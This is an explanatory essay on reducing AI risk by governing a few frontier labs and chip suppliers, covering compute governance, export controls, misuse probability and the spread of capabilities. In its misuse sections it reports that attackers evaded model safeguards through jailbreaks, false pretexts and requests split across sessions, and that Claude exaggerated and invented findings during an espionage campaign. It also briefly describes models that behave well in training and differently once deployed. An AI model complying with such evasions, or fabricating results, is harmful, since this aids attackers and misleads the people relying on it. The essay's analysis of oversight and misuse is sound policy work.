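# Which AI risks are reduced by governing a few labs and chip suppliers

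## What is governed when AI is governed through a few labs and chip suppliers?

Concentrated-actor governance means reducing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) by regulating the few companies that build the strongest AI models and the few that supply their chips. It depends on chokepoints, which are stages of AI production that few actors control and others cannot easily bypass. A government that can regulate those actors can influence much of the field without monitoring every programmer and start-up. How much this improves safety depends on the danger, because a rule that keeps a model away from criminals may do nothing about a model that its own developers have misunderstood.

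### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. The usual examples are the strongest models in Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini families.

The American company Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips in AI data centres but does not manufacture them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and it depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Data centres hold the finished chips by the thousand. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own many of the largest data centres and rent out capacity to others. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that most major AI developers either belong to one of these cloud companies or have a partnership with one.

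A developer then trains the model. Its engineers choose a design and a dataset, and run a program that repeatedly works through the data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the model predicts the data better. Training takes far more compute (computing power, measured in operations) than any single later use of the model. The developer then trains the model further, partly on human feedback, to make it more useful and better behaved.

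Training an AI model produces a large file, and whoever holds that file can run the model and alter it. Running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, while Sastry and colleagues describe training on tens of thousands. A government can therefore find a training run by looking for the building that houses it, but copies of the model are much harder to find.

Developers often use a new model inside the company, for instance to write code or run experiments, before anyone outside has access. This is called internal deployment, and the developer may never release the model. If it releases a closed model, the model stays on the developer's servers and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service, so the developer can refuse a request or shut an account. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it.

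### Why compute

Sastry and colleagues asked which of the inputs to AI (data, algorithms, compute and talent) a government could realistically regulate. They chose compute because of four properties it has.

It is detectable. Training at the frontier needs thousands of chips working together, and such clusters are hard to hide: by the paper's arithmetic, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before anyone has switched on the cooling. (A satellite picture shows the building, of course, and not what the chips inside are computing. Most large data centres do ordinary computing.)

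Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever has it can keep others from using it. A chip performs a limited number of operations per second, so the operations one user takes are unavailable to anyone else, and whoever possesses the chip can always turn it off. Ideas are harder to restrict. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed.

Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up each one's speed, so a law can set a numerical threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order required US developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Only three or four models had crossed that threshold by early 2024, according to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern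 Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024).

Finally, the chips come from a concentrated supply chain, which strengthens the other properties. A government that wants to know where the chips go can ask a handful of companies. New suppliers cannot appear quickly, because the ultraviolet machines used to make the chips took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Sastry and colleagues rated every ingredient, and the trained model that results, on the same scale:

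| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements. The column for trained models helps explain why rules on labs work best before a model's weights leave the lab. Few companies produce frontier models, so a regulator knows which companies to regulate, but a finished model is hard to detect and measure.

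From the four properties, Sastry and colleagues derive three capacities that a government gains:

- Visibility is knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. Cloud companies could report very large jobs, for example. They can often do this without reading a customer's data, since a cluster that serves users needs constant internet traffic while a cluster that trains a model mostly reads data stored on site, as Heim and colleagues note.
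- Allocation is influencing which systems get built, when and by whom. A government can subsidise chips for defensive research or withhold them from a rival. It could even buy a large reserve of compute and use it to speed up or slow down the whole field.
- Enforcement is responding when someone breaks a rule, for instance by cutting off a developer's compute. A more speculative version would let a risky training run start only when several parties had each given a cryptographic signature, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them.

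Sastry and colleagues give two reasons for governments to regulate how AI is made, even if rules on how people use a product are enough for most industries. First, regulators cannot find every use of a model, because a single copy needs so few chips and a thief or a foreign state may be running it. Second, some harms do not scale with the amount of use. A pathogen design can spread from one conversation, and a model available only to the developer's own staff might still reach the company's private code, including its own weights.

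This shows that governing compute is feasible, but not that it works or is wise. Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which such rules would bind, and *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, calls suspicion about this "healthy". The summary also describes what compute rules miss. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A small specialised model with dangerous abilities would fall below any threshold meant for frontier models, and as methods improve, more capabilities will fall below it too.

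### The levers

Some levers act on chips:

- Export controls. A company needs a licence before it ships chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries or customers.
- Registries. A public body keeps a record of who owns each AI chip and where it is.
- Customer checks. Chip sellers and cloud companies must find out who their customers are and who owns them.
- Limits in the hardware. A chip could report its location, or could connect at high speed to only a small number of other chips, so that a buyer could run models on it but not combine thousands for training.

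Others act on the labs:

- Reporting. The developer tells the government about its training runs, its safety practices and any serious incidents.
- Outside testing. People who do not work for the developer probe the model for dangerous abilities.
- Release review. A government sees the model before the public does, and may be able to hold it back.
- Security rules. The developer must protect the weights from hackers and from its own insiders.
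- Limits on training. The law caps the size of a training run, or requires permission before one starts.

The United States had chip export controls and customer checks in force by late 2026. A November 2026 rule requires licences for sales to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) and requires data centres and exporters to investigate who owns their customers, according to Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, aimed the rule at companies that use restricted chips remotely through data centres in third countries. Location tracking is still a bill, which Congress may fold into the annual defence act. The usual proposal is to send a chip a signal and use the delay in its reply to calculate its maximum distance. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*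 judged this feasible and fairly inexpensive, and a congressman says that Nvidia's staff privately agreed, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Registries and networking limits are also still proposals.

The labs face lighter rules. California's law SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risk and to report serious incidents, and it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). The companies design their own risk practices, and the state's role is to check what they disclose. Federal review before release is formally voluntary under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), but ten days after signing it, the government used export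 controls against two Anthropic models. Limits on training have been proposed but not adopted.

### Denying, delaying, attaching conditions

Governing labs and chip suppliers can reduce a risk by denying access to something, delaying a capability, or attaching conditions to its development. It helps to distinguish these methods because they fail in different ways.

Denial keeps chips or models out of particular hands, as when a government refuses an export licence or a developer closes a suspicious account. It suits risks that depend on who has the chips or models, and it works only while they stay with the people allowed to have them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Published model weights are even harder to contain, because no later licence can get them back. *How Export Controls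 Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) observes that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them.

A government that slows training or holds back a release for a month delays a capability but does not settle who eventually gets it. The delay helps only if people use the extra time. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, for example, a month gives companies time to repair those flaws before the model is released.

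Conditions let a developer go ahead if it does certain things. The model is medicine, where drug companies compete hard but rarely undercut each other on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) attributes this to strict approval rules, heavy liability, and patients and doctors who prefer drugs with a safety record. But a condition is only as good as the test used to check it. A clinical trial can show that a drug harms people. If no test can tell a trustworthy AI system from one that merely behaves well during tests, then passing a legally required test will be little evidence that a system is trustworthy.

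A single export rule can serve more than one purpose. In January 2026, the US government moved some chip exports to case-by-case review (Federal Register, 2026). The rule kept a presumption of denial for certain buyers and let others apply under conditions, including that the sale must not delay orders from American customers. That condition may be good industrial policy, but it does not make any model safer.

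### Five kinds of risk

Misuse is harm that a person or group deliberately causes with AI. The standard example is someone who uses a model to help design a new pathogen. Grey and Segerie worry that AI could let one motivated person do what used to take a team of experts.

Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, can occur without a bad actor. A system might behave well throughout training, then show different priorities once it is deployed and capable enough to act on them.

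An accident is unintended harm from error or failure in building, testing or running AI, whether or not the system is misaligned. Grey and Segerie retell a case from OpenAI's work on GPT-2, an early language model. Someone flipped a plus to a minus in the code that scored the model's answers, and overnight the training produced a fluent model that wrote the most offensive text it could. That model was misaligned by any ordinary standard, so the categories overlap. The remedies still differ, because a code review would have caught the sign error but can't fix a system that has learned the wrong aims from correct code.

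Power concentration occurs when a small group gains control over others and existing checks cannot correct it. A government might use AI surveillance to make hundreds of millions of people obey, with no court or election able to stop it. This could happen even if the AI works as its owners wish.

Racing, in which developers or states cut back on safety or care to stay ahead of rivals, differs from the other risks because it does harm only indirectly. Suppose one company shortens its safety tests to release sooner. Its competitors feel pressure to match it, and they all end up with less testing than any of them wanted and roughly the same places in the race. The harm comes later, if something goes wrong that the skipped tests would have caught.

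Grey and Segerie therefore class racing as an amplifier, a condition that makes other risks likelier and worse. When companies race, capabilities reach criminals before defences are ready, and researchers have less time to find out whether a system has the aims they intended. Companies also build AI into critical systems before anyone has worked out how to contain a failure. Grey and Segerie list accidents as an amplifier too, but an accident can injure people directly and a race cannot, so it makes more sense to count accidents among the harms. If a rule slows a race and fewer accidents follow, counting less racing and fewer accidents as separate benefits would count the same benefit twice.

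### The claim to be tested

Control over a few labs and chip suppliers may limit misuse and racing, but it does not by itself solve misalignment, accidents or power concentration. Misuse depends on who has access to a capability, and racing depends on how many developers compete and how hard, so controlling labs and chips can affect both. Misalignment and accidents can arise inside the companies that are still allowed to have the technology, and conditions on those companies help only as far as someone knows what to require. Power concentration is harder still to address, because control over labs and chips is itself a form of power, and whoever holds it may need checking.

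The claim could be wrong in either direction. If dangerous models become cheap to build or easy to copy, control over the frontier will not limit misuse for long. If haste is the main reason developers release systems they do not understand, slowing the race might also remove a large part of the misalignment and accident risk, even without rules on either.

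## Does control over a few developers keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them?

Very few people could build a frontier model. Anyone else who wants to do harm with one has to get it from a developer, with or without the developer's consent, so the developer has a chance to refuse. Refusing protects people most when a single misuser could do great damage and no other developer supplies the same capability.

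### How a malicious person gets a capability

The hardest way to get a dangerous capability is to train a model from scratch. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes 20,000 chips nearly five months. A terrorist cell can't do this, and chip makers, cloud companies and export officials have a chance to notice a state that tries. Chip suppliers have much less influence over the other ways.

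A person can also get the weights of a finished model. If the developer has published them, anyone can download them. Otherwise someone has to steal them, and the developer's security determines how hard that is. Chip controls do little to stop a person who has the weights, because running one copy takes few chips.

Most people will open an account on a closed service. The developer can refuse customers from certain countries, ask for identification, or reserve its strongest model for organisations it has vetted. But applicants can lie about who and where they are, and thieves can use someone else's account.

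An account holder still has to get past the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, screen requests and answers with separate programs called classifiers, and look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. Techniques that get a model to answer anyway are called jailbreaks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, compares two models released six months apart and finds that jailbreaking one for certain malicious requests took 40 times as much expert effort as jailbreaking the other. The institute still found vulnerabilities. In 2026, its researchers needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration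 problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

A safeguard that takes an expert six hours to bypass will stop a curious teenager, but not a criminal group that employs experts. Once somebody shares a working jailbreak, the teenager can use it too.

### How much the number of people matters

Suppose n actors can use a dangerous capability without restriction, and each misuses it with probability p. One actor refrains with probability 1 − p. If the actors are independent of one another, all n refrain with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one misuse is

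1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1%, this comes to 4.9% for 5 actors, 39.5% for 50 and 99.3% for 500.

That is a good argument for keeping the number of actors small where it is already small, but a much weaker one for reducing a large number. Cutting the number of actors from 500 to 250 lowers the chance of at least one misuse only from 99.3% to 91.9%. Whether the cut is worthwhile depends on the harm. If a single misuse could start a pandemic, the chance of at least one matters most. The harm from fraud adds up across victims, so the expected number of misuses, n times p, is more informative, and halving n halves it.

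Independence is a strong assumption, because the actors live in the same world. A war could give many of them a motive at once, a published jailbreak could give them all the means, and a software patch could make the capability useless to everyone. They also share whatever nobody yet knows about the technology. Say there is a 90% chance that a capability turns out to be no use to amateurs, in which case nobody misuses it, and a 10% chance that it works well, in which case each actor misuses it with probability 10%. Each actor's overall probability is still 1%, but the totals are very different:

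| Actors with unrestricted access | Chance of at least one misuse, actors independent | Chance of at least one misuse, shared uncertainty | Expected number of misuses (both cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.1% | 0.05 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 9.9% | 0.5 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 10.0% | 5 |

Reducing the number of actors from 500 to 5 cuts the risk about twentyfold if they are independent, but by a factor of less than two and a half under the shared uncertainty. Anyone who quotes the 99.3% as a forecast is therefore assuming something about how the actors' behaviour is related. The conclusion that fewer actors means less risk is more reliable than any estimate of how much less.

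Actors also differ in how likely they are to misuse a capability. One group with a 50% chance of misusing it is a bigger danger than fifty people with a 1% chance each, so vetting that keeps out the group does more good than a cap that keeps out the fifty people.

It would be a mistake to read n as the number of developers. What counts is the number of people or groups who can use the capability without working safeguards. Suppose a closed service has 100 million users, and one in a million can defeat its safeguards. That service adds 100 to n. A developer that publishes the weights of an equally capable model adds everyone who can download and run them, even if it is the only one of five developers to do so. A government could regulate four of the five perfectly and leave n almost where it was. (How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is a matter for the next section.)

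Malicious users can look for the least restrictive AI system in any country, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage" in *AI risks from non-state actors*. Because most of the top models come from the United States and China, Chan proposes that the two countries agree on common limits for cyber, chemical and biological requests.

### Claude Mythos Preview, a model held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to sell to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

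A developer has an interest in describing its product as too powerful to release, so outside tests matter. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute, reports two kinds of test. In the first, models had to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden string of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

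Nobody was defending the simulated network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but left open whether it could attack well-defended ones. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, of an industrial plant. A stronger version, which Anthropic's partners were using, later completed that simulation too, in 3 of 10 attempts.

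That later result comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits a flaw that has already been described to it. On the combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI did release publicly, was about three months ahead.

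The evidence that Mythos Preview helps find flaws is weaker than the evidence that it helps exploit them. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations rose to more than three times their 2025 level in May 2026, but those organisations had also just begun spending far more on looking for them. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI also reports a start-up's claim that small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore denied outsiders a large gain in exploiting flaws, but perhaps only a modest gain in finding them. An attacker has to do both, so the restriction still had some value.

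Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) describes a handful of people in a private online forum who got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it and kept using it for the next two weeks. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and the group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating. This is a small example of the n-actor problem. Anthropic had approved about 50 organisations, but the calculation has to include every employee, contractor and supplier of theirs who can reach the model.

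The evidence is mixed on whether defenders used their head start. In *Project Glasswing: An initial update*, published in May, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model rated serious and confirmed that about 91% were real, though only 62% were as serious as rated. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

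In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier points out that almost none of the flaws had patches, finds something "fishy" in the data, and objects that Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic says that publishing details before a patch exists would help attackers, and security researchers do normally wait up to 90 days. That is a fair reason for the secrecy, but it left outsiders unable to check most of the claims at the time. The patching figures also show that the delay ran into trouble because finding flaws had become fast, while repairing them still depended on a few overworked people.

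On 2 June 2026, Anthropic widened access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that defence would eventually require giving the best cyber tools to hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals, but wrote that no developer it knew of yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions and judged the safeguards now "robust enough for a general release" (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*).

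Those two statements, made a week apart, are hard to reconcile. One possible explanation is that Anthropic had given up, for the time being, on distinguishing attackers from defenders. That is hard to do because both make similar requests. Diverting nearly all cyber requests is easier, but defenders then need a separate channel, which Anthropic provided. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the company offered the same model with fewer safeguards as a new version of Mythos, and since October security professionals can apply for three levels of access.

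This arrangement is probably the best a closed developer can offer, but protecting most of the world's software requires giving many defenders access, and every organisation admitted adds people who could leak or misuse the capability. Expanding from 50 organisations to 100,000 would keep the chance of misuse the same only if each one became about 2,000 times less likely to cause it, which would require extraordinarily good vetting.

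### Misuse that developers catch on their own services

A developer that offers its model as a closed service can also monitor how people use it. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, and they had given Claude a false account of the work's purpose. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, which slowed the attackers because they had to check everything.

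Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and warned victims and the authorities. It could have done none of this if the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers. But the successful intrusions had already happened. The safeguards meant to make the model refuse had failed, and Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it was so persistent.

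Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic used automated checks and its own investigators to find and ban 832 accounts for cyber misuse. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many misusers Anthropic missed, and a rise in bans could mean either better detection or more misuse.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company stopped from December 2025 to August 2026, and a few of the cases show how control can fail. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many of its requests, but some got through, partly because the group hid its aims and spread the work over many sessions. After test-firing a rocket, apparently without success, the group returned to Claude within hours to work out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had a simulation toolkit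 that runs without Claude. In another case, criminals stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so vetting the original customer would not have helped.

Only one of these cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. The stricter safeguards may have worked, but misuse of the newer models may also have been harder to detect or not had time to develop, since Fable had been public for less than three months when the period ended.

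The model was less important to the harm in OpenAI's cases. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign whose accounts the company had banned. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The first article dates from July 2025, fifteen months before OpenAI announced the bans. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, some of which spread far enough that officials had to deny them. Both groups hid their location to get access, and OpenAI doesn't allow users in Russia.

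Losing ChatGPT will have inconvenienced these operators, but they can still run influence campaigns without it. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian group mostly used it to write reports to its superiors. The group's local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, wrote much of the centre's research themselves. Articles placed in established outlets reached more people than the fake social media accounts. OpenAI compared both campaigns to operations from before AI.

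Each developer also sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some threat actors use several AI models at different stages. In one of Anthropic's cases, a researcher in China was building software to plan attacks on air defences and had connected the software to a second model on an internal network. Banning the researcher's Claude account removed the better model but left the other one running. Concentration helps modestly here, because five companies can exchange information about a suspicious customer much more easily than five hundred can.

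### What the laboratory evidence says about biology

The chance of at least one misuse is most frightening in biology, because a pathogen can spread by itself. But a model's answer is also furthest from causing harm in this field, since somebody still has to do the laboratory work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Everyone then attempted the same tasks in a real laboratory. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference well within chance.

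A randomised trial with physical work is much better evidence than a written test. On written measures, the AI Security Institute found models up to 90% better than human experts at giving advice on laboratory problems, but good advice was evidently not enough for most novices to complete the physical work.

Still, only about nine people in the trial finished the core tasks, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. People with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. When the researchers pooled these, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a noticeable hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling). The trial rules out that mid-2025 models turned ordinary novices into competent virologists, but not a smaller effect, which could matter with enough novices.

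The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, or about users who are already trained. The AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Laboratory skill may improve much more slowly, since models can't do the physical work, but a result from the summer of 2025 is old by now. Anthropic similarly judges that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that this no longer justifies light safeguards on its current models. Repeating the trial with current models and a group of trained biologists would be more useful than further argument about the old result.

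Specialised biological models are a separate problem because they may need little compute. Chan singles out as especially risky the tools for engineering proteins and for designing viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells. AlphaFold 2's training run took under 10^23 operations, which by the same arithmetic is about a month's work for 100 H100 chips, and a university or a small company can rent that many. The rescinded American order set a lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but AlphaFold 2 would have fallen below even that.

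Lowering the general threshold would not help much. A rule that caught every run of 10^23 operations would cover a great deal of harmless research, and Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. A government could instead regulate further by subject, as the order's biological threshold began to do, for example by requiring safety review for any model trained on data about dangerous viruses. That would be a rule about biology, so control over a few frontier labs and chip suppliers would contribute little to it. Such control would also contribute little to checks on customers who order synthetic DNA, which Michael O'Hanlon suggests in a reply to Chan and which belong to the wider debate about resilience.

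### States, and the developers themselves

Capable states are hard to keep out by any of these means. A state can train its own models, steal weights or rent compute abroad, and it can wait. If the estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips is roughly right and the chips are about as fast as an H100, they could support more than twenty simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each. States also use commercial products. Anthropic's September report links one operator to Russian espionage. That operator used Claude at every stage of a campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

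Restrictions hinder a state's spies, who preferred Claude to their other tools and must rebuild on a worse or less familiar one after each ban. Chip controls can also raise the price of the alternative. But a hostile intelligence service with access to a dangerous capability is almost certain to use it for espionage, however few other actors have access. It may be far less likely to use it for a mass-casualty attack, because other governments can find out who did it and retaliate. Access control is therefore most useful against people whom threats of retaliation don't deter, such as small groups and lone attackers.

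Control over a few developers also fails to stop misuse by people inside those companies. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for weeks before the public knew about it, and found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. They reported the flaws so that others could fix them, but a dishonest employee could have sold a few, or a dishonest company could have kept them all. Making frontier models scarcer also makes what a dishonest insider could take more valuable.

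Rules for labs can reduce the risk that a single employee misuses a model. A law might require that two people approve any use of a model without safeguards, and that someone outside the project read the logs. Banks commonly take precautions like these. They work less well against a chief executive who can overrule both approvers, or against a government that asks the company for the model without safeguards and tells it to keep the request secret.

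## How long do restrictions last before the capability spreads?

A developer that withholds a dangerous model protects people only until somebody else can build, copy or download an equally capable one. According to measurements published in 2026, this takes roughly two to seven months after the first model comes out. That delay may help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how quickly people can fix the weaknesses an attacker would use the model to exploit.

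### Why capabilities get cheaper

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why no developer keeps a capability to itself for long. Their subject is compute efficiency, meaning how good a model a developer gets for the money it spends on training compute. They write a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the investment in dollars, f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a, so the same money buys more every year. Training a program to label the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

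Rising efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given sum buys better performance over time, so whoever spends the most reaches new levels first.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a very large company, a mid-sized one and an individual, and a capability X that appears once a model is good enough. At first, none of them can train a model that has X. As efficiency improves, the large company trains one, then the mid-sized company can, and eventually the individual can too. By then the large company is far past X and may have discovered a second dangerous capability that nobody else has yet.

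A regulator who watches the biggest spenders will therefore usually see a dangerous capability while few people have it, but can't stop it from spreading. The large company's lead is still useful after that, because the company can use its stronger model to defend against people who have only the earlier capability. The lead stops being useful if performance hits a ceiling. For example, once a model can design a working weapon, a better model may add little, so followers can catch up on the capability that matters.

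Actual leads can be longer or shorter than in this example. Leading companies have raised their spending faster than everyone else and have largely stopped publishing their methods, which lengthens their lead. But followers can often download a finished model, whereas in the example they have to train their own.

### What a sixfold yearly gain does to a training run

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^26 / 6^t operations after t years. The table also shows the operations needed with a threefold yearly gain, in case the estimate is too high. For the sixfold case, it includes the number of H100 chips needed to finish training in about five months at the speed assumed in the previous section.

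| Years from now | Operations, sixfold gain | H100 chips for a five-month run | Operations, threefold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 20,000 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3,300 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 560 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 93 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

So a training run that takes 20,000 chips today would fit in a small rented part of an ordinary data centre in three years. The cost falls even faster because chips also get cheaper. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report for AI chips, the cost drops about 70-fold in two years and 600-fold in three.

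These figures apply to a developer who knows the best methods of the day. A follower who has to rediscover what the leading labs keep secret will take longer, and the average may hide capabilities whose training requirements fall much more slowly. Still, real models show the general pattern. Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, and that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026 by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, took 5.8 × 10^24. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's general capability index, and GPT-4 scores 126. For comparison, about 8 points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5.

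### What is left of compute thresholds

A law that applies above a fixed number of training operations covers fewer of the capabilities it was meant to cover as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will need fewer than the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about fifteen months.

Compute thresholds already miss some frontier models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high, and that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capability.

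President Biden's reporting rule would have missed most of the year's Claude models if it had survived. California's SB 53 also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. A company that has crossed it once still counts as a frontier developer under that law, but the duties for each new frontier model don't apply to models below the threshold. The EU's lower threshold probably still covers many of these models, and the European Commission can designate others individually. But the threshold is too high to cover the strongest models that anyone could download last winter. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, all Chinese open-weight models released in December 2025 or January 2026, were trained with 4.2 to 5.8 × 10^24 operations.

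Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year to keep pace, but after three years they would be regulating anyone with a hundred chips. They could instead regulate any developer whose total spending on AI research passes some level, whatever the size of a particular run. This seems better, since a company's budget is harder to shrink than its final training run. They could also regulate models that show dangerous capabilities in tests. But nobody can test a model until it exists, and by then its developer's staff may already be using it, whereas an engineer can calculate the number of operations in a run before it starts.

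Chips still matter. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A government can slow those experiments by limiting a developer's total stock of chips, but counting only the operations in one training run becomes a less reliable way to predict the model's capability each year.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

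The most direct way to find out how long a restriction lasts is to measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Researchers did this in several ways in 2026, and their results differ by months depending on the method.

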